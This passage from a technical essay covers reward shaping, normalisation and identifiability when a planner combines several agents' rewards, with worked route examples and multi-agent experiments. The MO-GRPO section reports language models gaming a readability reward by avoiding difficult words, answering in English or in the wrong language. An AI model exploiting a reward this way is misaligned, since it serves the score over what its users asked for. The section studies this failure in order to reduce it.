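where $m$ is the number of actions and $\mu_i(s)$ is the mean of $Q_i$ over them. Shaping lowers $Q_i(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action, so it lowers $\mu_i(s)$ by the same amount and leaves $\sigma_i^2$ unchanged. This version therefore also survives a hidden potential, although the policy now affects the weights that in turn determine the policy. The variances settled down in their experiments, which used small grid worlds based on trolley problems.

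Ecoffet and Lehman compared variance normalisation with a method that gives each theory an equal budget of votes to use on the actions it prefers. That method encouraged tactical voting, because a theory that only slightly preferred one action might use its whole budget on it, which could rule out a compromise that no theory ranked first. Variance normalisation avoids this by calculating votes directly from the returns, but they found it more sensitive to irrelevant alternatives.

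### Choosing one reward from each shaping class

A planner who wants to measure step rewards can first remove the hidden potential. A canonicalisation does this by replacing all rewards that differ only by potential shaping with a single representative. Gleave and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 with EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions. STARC, a later family of measures that Skalse helped develop, divides each canonical reward by its size before comparing the rewards.

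*Calculus on MDPs* criticises the canonicalisation in EPIC for using rewards on transitions known to be impossible, which can make two reward functions look unreasonably far apart. It proposes choosing the reward for which, at every state, the weighted total reward on transitions out of it equals $\gamma$ times the weighted total on transitions into it. Every shaping class contains exactly one such reward, and it has the smallest weighted sum of squares in the class.

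With equal weights and no discounting, Ben's canonical reward on the two original routes is −0.5 per step on the left and 0.5 per step on the right, whatever potential his inferred reward contained. Ann's is 0.75 per step on the left and −0.75 per step on the right. If the planner adds these, the route totals are 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right, so left is still ahead by 1. Canonicalisation makes no difference to a plain sum because shaping didn't affect it.

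It matters once the planner divides each agent's reward by its size, the square root of the sum of squares. The size is 1.5 for Ann and 1 for Ben. Dividing by these gives each of them a stake of 2, so the routes tie, as they did under range normalisation.

This is variance normalisation in another form. Suppose there are several separate two-step routes with returns $G_1,\ldots,G_m$. To keep the squares small, the canonical reward splits each return evenly between its two steps, after subtracting a constant $k$ from every return. The sum of squares is then

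$$\sum_r 2\Big(\frac{G_r-k}{2}\Big)^2=\frac12\sum_r(G_r-k)^2,$$

which is smallest when $k$ is the mean return. The size of the canonical reward is therefore proportional to the standard deviation of the returns, and doubling the weight on the steps through the swamp has the same effect as listing the swamp twice. *Calculus on MDPs* is open about the need to choose weights. Equal weights may seem natural when there are finitely many states, but in a continuous space the result depends on which coordinates one uses.

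Dividing by size is reasonable when comparing two candidate rewards for one agent, since scaling a reward by a positive factor doesn't change that agent's best policy. Dividing Ann's and Ben's rewards by their sizes before adding them assumes that their preferences are equally strong. Canonicalisation keeps hidden potentials from affecting this assumption, but provides no evidence that it is true.

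### Normalising rewards during training

Designers who train language models on several rewards face a similar problem. A popular training method called GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each prompt. It adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Answers that score above average become more likely. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that this makes the model learn mostly from whichever reward varies most. They normalise each reward separately before adding:

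$$A_g=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_i(o_g)-\operatorname{mean}(R_i)}{\operatorname{std}(R_i)},$$

where $o_g$ is one answer and the mean and standard deviation are over the group.

They prove that if the $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the total in the limit of a large group. The rewards have "equal say" in the sense that these correlations are equal. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with the plain sum are about 0.20 and 0.98. When each reward is normalised separately, both correlations are about 0.71. Multiplying any reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change how the method ranks answers.

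In one experiment, small language models translated English into Japanese and received one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Trained with GRPO, a Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and sometimes by answering in English. Its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With MO-GRPO, the scores were 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini judged each trained model's translations against the original model's, and preferred the GRPO model's 35.6% of the time and the MO-GRPO model's 68.8% of the time.

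MO-GRPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller when the rewards were better. In translations into Chinese, GRPO raised the share of answers in the wrong language from 14.7% to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. When Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for the wrong language, the share fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the judge preferred their translations to the original model's 71.5% and 74.0% of the time, respectively. Much of GRPO's earlier failure therefore came from a reward that the model could exploit, and normalisation had limited the damage.

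MO-GRPO is a narrow method because it normalises rewards separately for each prompt. If the answers to one prompt hardly differ in readability, it stretches their tiny differences to the same spread as large differences on another prompt. The researchers also tried something closer to a broad method, using fixed means and standard deviations from an earlier set of translations. It performed almost as well, and they concluded that a reasonable scale was what mattered. But they warn that these statistics vary between kinds of text, which can make learning unstable.

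In another test, one reward favoured long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the first reward at the expense of the second, while MO-GRPO left both close to where they started. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right result when rewards conflict and both matter. They acknowledge that equal weights are a poor choice when one objective matters more, as safety might compared with style. A designer can decide which objective matters more and set the weights accordingly, but setting weights for people requires the comparison between them that the planner lacked.

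Other methods are designed to keep working when every agent's reward is rescaled in the same way. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each learn from their own reward and can reward or penalise one another. In each training epoch $m$, an outside process replaces every agent's reward $r$ with $c_mr+b_m$, where $c_m$ is positive. The paper's method, DRIVE, sets the incentives between agents using differences between rewards.

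In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, two agents get −1 each if they cooperate and −2 each if they both defect. A lone defector gets 0, and the other agent gets −3. The defector reports its 0. Its partner subtracts that from its own average reward, which is −3 if this keeps happening, and replies with the difference. The resulting transfer of 3 swaps their rewards, so the defector ends up worse off than if it had cooperated. If every reward is ten times as large, so is the transfer. An older method, MATE, uses a fixed transfer of 1, which is just enough in the original game, but the agents would need a transfer of 10 after the rescaling.

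DRIVE's agents also normalise their own returns in each epoch, which removes a common factor from their updates. Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the prisoner's dilemma and three grid games, with 20 runs of 4,000 epochs each. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE agents cooperated about equally well in the grid games. Under four schedules of changing rewards, cooperation among MATE agents fell in all but one combination of game and schedule. Cooperation among DRIVE agents stayed almost the same, apart from brief dips when the scale factor came close to zero.

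The evidence on offsets is weaker. The proof assumes that adding a constant $b$ to the reward at every step adds the same amount to the return from each step onwards. But in a game of 150 steps with $\gamma=0.95$, it adds about $20b$ to the return from the first step and only $b$ to the return from the last, so subtracting one average doesn't remove it exactly. The experiments were unlikely to reveal this, because the only constant they added was 0.001.

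A welfare sum already gives the same ranking when everyone's rewards are scaled by a common factor, so DRIVE's invariance doesn't help a planner whose agents' rewards are scaled by different factors. DRIVE also depends on comparable units. If only the second agent's rewards tripled, mutual cooperation would give the agents −1 and −3. The first agent would then appear to gain by making the second worse off, and the payments would penalise the first agent for cooperating.

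## When behaviour leaves more open than shaping, scale and offset

Suppose that the planner has settled the questions of scale and zero. There are now three routes, all equally long, and the planner knows in comparable units what each person's best and worst routes are worth. These are the true returns:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann's return | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben's return | 0 | 3 | 4 |
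| Welfare sum | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The middle route has the highest sum because it gives each person only 1 less than their favourite. If the planner's version of Ann's reward gave her 0.5 on the middle route instead of 3, the sums would be 4, 3.5 and 4, and the middle route would look like the worst of the three. Ann would still rank the routes in the same order, and her returns would still run from 0 to 4.

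Neither a hidden potential nor a change of scale could produce this error. Shaping would keep the gap of 1 between Ann's left and middle routes, and rescaling would multiply every gap by the same factor. Here the gap between left and middle has grown from 1 to 3.5, while the gap between middle and right has shrunk from 3 to 0.5. Range normalisation leaves the error in place because it uses only the best and worst returns.

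### What a best policy reveals

An observer who sees only Ann's best policy learns which actions are best in each state, but not how much worse the others are. Skalse and colleagues describe what this leaves open. They call a change from $R$ to $R'$ an optimality-preserving transformation if there is a function $\Psi$ of the state such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

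for every state and action, with equality exactly when $a$ is a best action under $R$. Here $\Psi(s)$ is the highest expected return available from $s$ under the new reward. The actions that were best before still achieve it, and all others fall short.

Their Theorem 3.2 states that a best policy determines the reward up to these transformations if it takes every best action with nonzero probability. Without that condition, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour, because all actions would tie.

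To see what this does to a welfare sum, let $\kappa(s,a)\ge0$ be the shortfall, the amount by which the left-hand side is below $\Psi(s)$. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R'(s,a,s')]=\Psi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Psi(s')]-\kappa(s,a).$$

The first two terms are potential shaping with $\Phi=-\Psi$, so they add the same amount to the return of every policy. Therefore

$$J'(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[\Psi(s_0)]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\kappa(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

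Ann's best policy shows where $\kappa$ is zero, but any positive values fit everywhere else. These values matter when the planner maximises the sum of the agents' returns, because the best joint policy is the one with the smallest total shortfall. On the middle route, Ben's shortfall is 1 and Ann's is either 1 or 3.5, so the total is 2 or 4.5. The total on either of the other routes is 4, so the middle route is best if Ann's shortfall there is 1 but not if it is 3.5.

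If one joint policy is best for everybody, its total shortfall is zero and the planner can safely choose it. Otherwise, even seeing Ann choose when the left-hand route is closed would show only that she prefers the middle route to the right-hand one, and her return on the middle route could still be anything between 0 and 4.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the framework of Skalse and colleagues shows whether such an ambiguity can cause a wrong choice, but not how large the resulting loss could be. They also point out that most reward-learning programs pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose instead choosing the option whose worst possible loss, over all the rewards that fit, is smallest.

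We can apply this rule to the welfare sum. If the planner knows that the middle route gives Ben 3 but knows only Ann's ranking and range, the sum on the middle route lies between 3 and 7. The middle route could then lose almost 1 compared with the best choice, while either of the others could lose almost 3. So the planner should take the middle route or, if randomising is allowed, take it three-quarters of the time, which keeps the expected loss below 0.75. If Ben's return on the middle route is also unknown, the sum there could be anything from 0 to 8. Any single route could then lose almost 4, and even the best lottery could lose almost 2. The rule gives a reasonable choice in both cases, but in the second the planner would do better to collect more data.

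### Data that locate the middle route

We could find out how much the middle route is worth to Ann by offering her a choice between it and a lottery that gives her the left-hand route with probability $q$ and the right-hand route otherwise. The lottery is worth $4q$ to her, so she is indifferent at $q=3/4$ if the middle route is worth 3, and at $q=1/8$ if it is worth 0.5.

The planner can get the same evidence by observing Ann in several environments instead of asking her. Suppose a new road takes her to the left-hand route with probability $q$ and to the right-hand route otherwise. If she knows $q$ and always chooses what is best for her, her choice between this road and the middle route shows whether the middle route is worth more or less than $4q$. The first observation, at $q=1/2$, distinguishes a value of 3 from a value of 0.5. By choosing $q$ well each time, the planner can halve the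 range of possible values with every observation, from 4 to about 0.004 after ten.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a similar problem for agents who choose noisily. It examines which dynamics a learner should select to identify a reward from as few demonstrations as possible, and gives algorithms with guarantees on how many demonstrations they require.

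Noisy choices in a single environment can also locate the middle route. In the Boltzmann choice model with $\beta=1$, Ann's choices among the three routes would be:

| Value of the middle route to Ann | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 3% | 2% |

As with two options, the planner can work out each gap multiplied by $\beta$ from the frequencies. In the first row, this gives $\beta$ and $3\beta$, so the middle route lies three-quarters of the way up from the right route to the left, even if the planner doesn't know $\beta$. Only the scale is then undetermined, and here the planner can set it from Ann's range, which is already known to be 4.

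Ann's mistakes are informative because she makes small ones more often than large ones. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons between stretches of behaviour: comparisons with Boltzmann noise leave less undetermined about the reward than perfectly accurate ones do. They also warn that the result depends heavily on the form of the noise.

A planner who misunderstands why Ann makes mistakes can avoid the best route. Suppose that the middle route is worth 3 to Ann, but that she picks a route at random on one day in five and takes her favourite on the other four. She then goes left 87% of the time and takes each of the other routes 7% of the time. A planner who assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the middle and right-hand routes are equally good for her. With her range fixed at 4, her inferred return on the middle route is 0. The sums become 4, 3 and 4, so the planner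 avoids the middle route, which is actually the best.

### When an action leads somewhere new

A second environment helps the planner to learn a reward. But if the planner learns in one environment and plans in another, some changes to the reward that were harmless under the first environment's dynamics can alter the choice.

One of these is successor-state redistribution, which preserves an action's average reward only under the old dynamics. Suppose a bus takes Ben to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability, and the ride is worth 1 to him wherever it ends. A reward of 21 for arriving at $x$ and −19 for arriving at $y$ has the same average, so it predicts the same choices about whether to take the bus. Now suppose the bus starts going to $y$ three times out of four. The ride is still worth 1 to Ben, but the planner calculates

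$$0.25\times21+0.75\times(-19)=-9.$$

Other rewards that fit the old data would give any other number. If $u$ is the reward for arriving at $x$ and $v$ the reward for arriving at $y$, the data require only that $\frac12u+\frac12v=1$. The planner's new estimate is $\frac14u+\frac34v$. For any target $L$, we can solve

$$\tfrac12u+\tfrac12v=1,\qquad\tfrac14u+\tfrac34v=L,$$

because neither list of probabilities is a multiple of the other. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. For every state and action whose dynamics have changed, some redistribution of the true reward gives whatever expected reward we like under the new dynamics, while leaving all the old expected rewards intact.

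The theorem does not limit the size of the rewards, but a planner often can. If the two rewards are $1-t$ and $1+t$, and the probability of $y$ rises from $\frac12$ to $\frac12+\delta$, the estimate becomes $1+2\delta t$. If the probability rises by one percentage point and $t$ is between −5 and 5, the error is at most 0.1. A small change in the dynamics can therefore cause a large error only if the hidden rewards are very large.

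Transitions that were impossible in the old environment are worse, because the data don't constrain their rewards at all. If the bus had always gone to $x$, the reward for arriving at $y$ by bus would be whatever the learning program happened to assign.

Asking Ben to compare complete journeys would help, since he could then say whether he minds arriving at $y$ rather than $x$. His preferences between lotteries over journeys rule out redistribution on any transition that can occur but leave his scale open, while noisy behaviour with a known $\beta$ fixes his scale but leaves redistribution open. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that combining two sources determines the reward more closely than either does alone when each removes some ambiguity that the other leaves. For a fixed set of dynamics, these two would leave only potential shaping and the rewards on unreachable transitions.

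### Shaping written on the action

A planner might try to avoid redistribution by assuming that Ben's reward depends only on his state and action, not on the next state. This removes redistribution because rewards can no longer differ between next states, but potential shaping can then go wrong.

With the two original routes and the potential $\Phi(s_0)=3$, $\Phi(x)=-10$ and $\Phi(y)=10$, Ben's shaped step rewards were −13 for going left, 7 for going right, 10 at $x$ and −8 at $y$. Because left always led to $x$, a program could record the −13 as the reward for the action "left" without mentioning $x$, and the record would fit everything Ben did.

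Now suppose Ann controls a gate beyond the start and begins to set it so that left leads to $y$. Ben's true return from going left becomes 2. Correct shaping would lower this by $\Phi(s_0)=3$, to −1, because the first step would now earn $0+10-3=7$ and the second −8. But the planner uses the recorded −13 for the first step instead of 7, so it gets $-13-8=-21$.

Both of Ben's actions now lead to $y$ and are equally good for him, yet the planner thinks going right is better by 20. If going left also saved Ann a toll of 1, left would have the higher true sum, and the planner would still go right.

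In general, the recorded reward contains the expected potential of the next state under the old dynamics, when it should contain the expectation under the new ones. The error in the expected reward at each step is

$$\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\Phi(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\Phi(s')]\big),$$

which is $-10-10=-20$ for Ben. The same thing happens with random dynamics. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for every state–action reward that fits a policy $\pi_t$ under the maximum-entropy model of noisy choice:

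$$r_t(s,a)=\log\pi_t(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]+\nu_t(s).$$

The function $\nu_t$ is arbitrary except that it must be zero at the end. If we set $\Phi_t=-\nu_t$, the last two terms are potential shaping, averaged over the next states that the agent's actions led to during the observations.

Limiting the size of the step rewards helps here too, though perhaps not enough. If the planner knows that all of Ben's step rewards lie between 0 and 2, the recorded rewards for left and right can differ by at most 2, and so can $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(y)$. The error after Ann moves the gate is then at most 2 instead of 20, but it could still exceed the margin of 1 by which the planner originally chose left.

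The error disappears under the stronger assumption that Ben's reward depends only on the state he is in. Going left and going right must then earn the same first reward, so $\Phi(x)$ must equal $\Phi(y)$, and the potential shifts his total by the same amount wherever the gate sends him. The assumption fails if Ben dislikes the left turn itself, for example because it is steep.

### Partners as part of the environment

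The gate matters because a planner who maximises a welfare sum changes what everyone does. The states that Ben's actions lead to depend partly on what Ann does, so the dynamics he faced while the planner observed the agents may differ from those he will face under the new joint policy, even if nothing in the physical environment changes.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse this case for agents who respond noisily to one another. Each agent follows a version of the Boltzmann model in which the value of an action is its average over what the other agents might do. Their Proposition 1 concerns what an observer can learn from one such group. It states that the agents' own rewards are determined only up to

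$$\delta r_i(s,a_i)=\gamma\sum_{s'}T_{a_i}^{\pi_{-i}}(s'\mid s)\,\phi(s')-\phi(s),$$

where $T_{a_i}^{\pi_{-i}}$ gives the probabilities of the next states when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and the others follow their current policies, $\pi_{-i}$. This is the shaping term in Ben's record. It depends on the partners' policies, so it stops cancelling when the partners change what they do.

For the same reason, seeing an agent with different partners can reveal the hidden potential. Let $\ell$ and $r$ be Ben's step rewards for going left and right, and $a$ and $b$ his rewards at $x$ and $y$. With the gate in its old position and $\beta=1$, he goes right 88% of the time, so the planner learns that

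$$(\ell+a)-(r+b)=-2.$$

With the gate in its new position, he goes each way half of the time, so

$$(\ell+b)-(r+b)=0.$$

It follows that $\ell=r$ and $b=a+2$, and only the level of Ben's return remains undetermined. The reward with the hidden potential satisfies the first equation but not the second, since $-13-7=-20$. Under that reward, Ben would almost never go left.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing a selfish agent with two groups of partners is enough to determine its reward, up to a constant added at every step, if its actions lead to sufficiently different states in the two groups. The formal condition is on the rank of a matrix built from the two groups' dynamics. They concede that this condition is hard to check in practice and that an observer often can't choose who works with whom.

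A learner who is also a player has more control. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner varies its own policy to create different environments for the other player, which helps to identify that player's reward. Ann could do this by moving the gate on purpose. Noise matters here as well. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) shows that a single Nash equilibrium can fit many sets of rewards, and these may even describe different types of game.

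### Agents who care about each other

When agents interact, a reward inferred from one agent's behaviour may also include concern for the others. Villin and Dimitrakakis model the reward that drives agent $i$ in a group of $n$ as

$$R_i(s,\mathbf a)=r_i(s,a_i)+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}r_k(s,a_k).$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $\lambda_i$ is its level of altruism. An agent with $\lambda_i=0$ is selfish, one with $\lambda_i=1$ gives the others' average reward as much weight as its own, and one with a negative $\lambda_i$ wants the others to do badly. The model assumes that agents know one another's rewards and care equally about everyone they work with.

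Adding up the $R_i$ gives a different total from adding up the $r_i$. For Ann and Ben, the sum is

$$R_{\text{Ann}}+R_{\text{Ben}}=(1+\lambda_{\text{Ben}})\,r_{\text{Ann}}+(1+\lambda_{\text{Ann}})\,r_{\text{Ben}}.$$

A person's own reward therefore counts for more in the sum if the other person cares about them. Suppose that Ann has $\lambda=1$ and Ben is selfish. On the two original routes, her inferred returns are $4+0=4$ on the left and $1+2=3$ on the right. She still prefers left, but the sums are now 4 and 5, so the planner goes right and Ben gets 2 instead of 0 because Ann cares about him. If Ben were spiteful instead, with $\lambda=-1$, Ann's own reward would drop out of the sum.

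A planner could justify counting Ann's concern for Ben by arguing that she really is better off when he is, but the same argument would justify counting Ben's spite toward Ann. A planner who wants to exclude either has to separate $\lambda_i$ from $r_i$.

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that the agents' behaviour determines every $\lambda_i$ exactly and every $r_i$ up to a constant if there is one more agent than a group can hold, each agent appears in two groups, and those groups meet the rank condition. In the best case, three groups are enough. The theorem avoids the problem of scale by assuming that the observer knows $\beta$ and that it is the same for everyone.

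### The kitchen experiment

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested these ideas with a program that first estimates how each agent behaves in each group, then favours rewards under which that behaviour is close to a noisy best response. In randomly generated three-player games, they scaled the errors so that random guessing would have an error of 1. The program's error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with demonstrations from four groups and 0.352 with the same number of demonstrations from only one. A slower program that calculated the agents' equilibrium directly had errors of 0.040 and 0.059, respectively. The benefit of several groups therefore depended a good deal on the method, although the slower program was less reliable in four-player games.

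The main test was a small cooking game with three simulated chefs, two of whom worked on each shift. One received a reward for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and the third for both. All three were selfish or slightly spiteful, with $\lambda$ between −0.25 and 0. The program's input was 1,000 demonstrations, either all from one pair or split among the three possible pairs.

The researchers then replaced one chef in the first pair with an AI partner, which maximised the replaced chef's inferred reward plus a chosen multiple of the remaining chef's inferred reward. With a multiple of 1, the AI partner maximises the sum of the two inferred rewards, as the planner does, although here the remaining chef pursues its own reward. The researchers measured how far the remaining chef's return differed from its return with a partner that knew the true rewards, and averaged this difference over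 many multiples.

| Method | Chef value error |
| --- | --- |
| The new program, three pairs | 0.025 |
| The new program, one pair | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.450 |

MAMQL, an earlier method, learns from a single group. When the researchers told its AI partner to be more altruistic, the other chef did no better and sometimes worse. So an AI that adds up wrongly inferred rewards can harm the person it is supposed to help.

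The fall from 0.330 to 0.025 is strong evidence that several pairs helped this program in this kitchen. But the chefs were simulations that followed the noisy-response model, and there were only five runs. The errors also combine the effects of several ambiguities, not only shaping. With one pair, the program could have mistaken spite for a chef's own reward, recorded a potential that depended on the partner, or filled in rewards for states the chefs rarely visited. Splitting the data among three pairs could have reduced all of these errors. To isolate shaping, one could tell the program each chef's true $\lambda$ and own reward up to a potential, and then change only the partner's policy.
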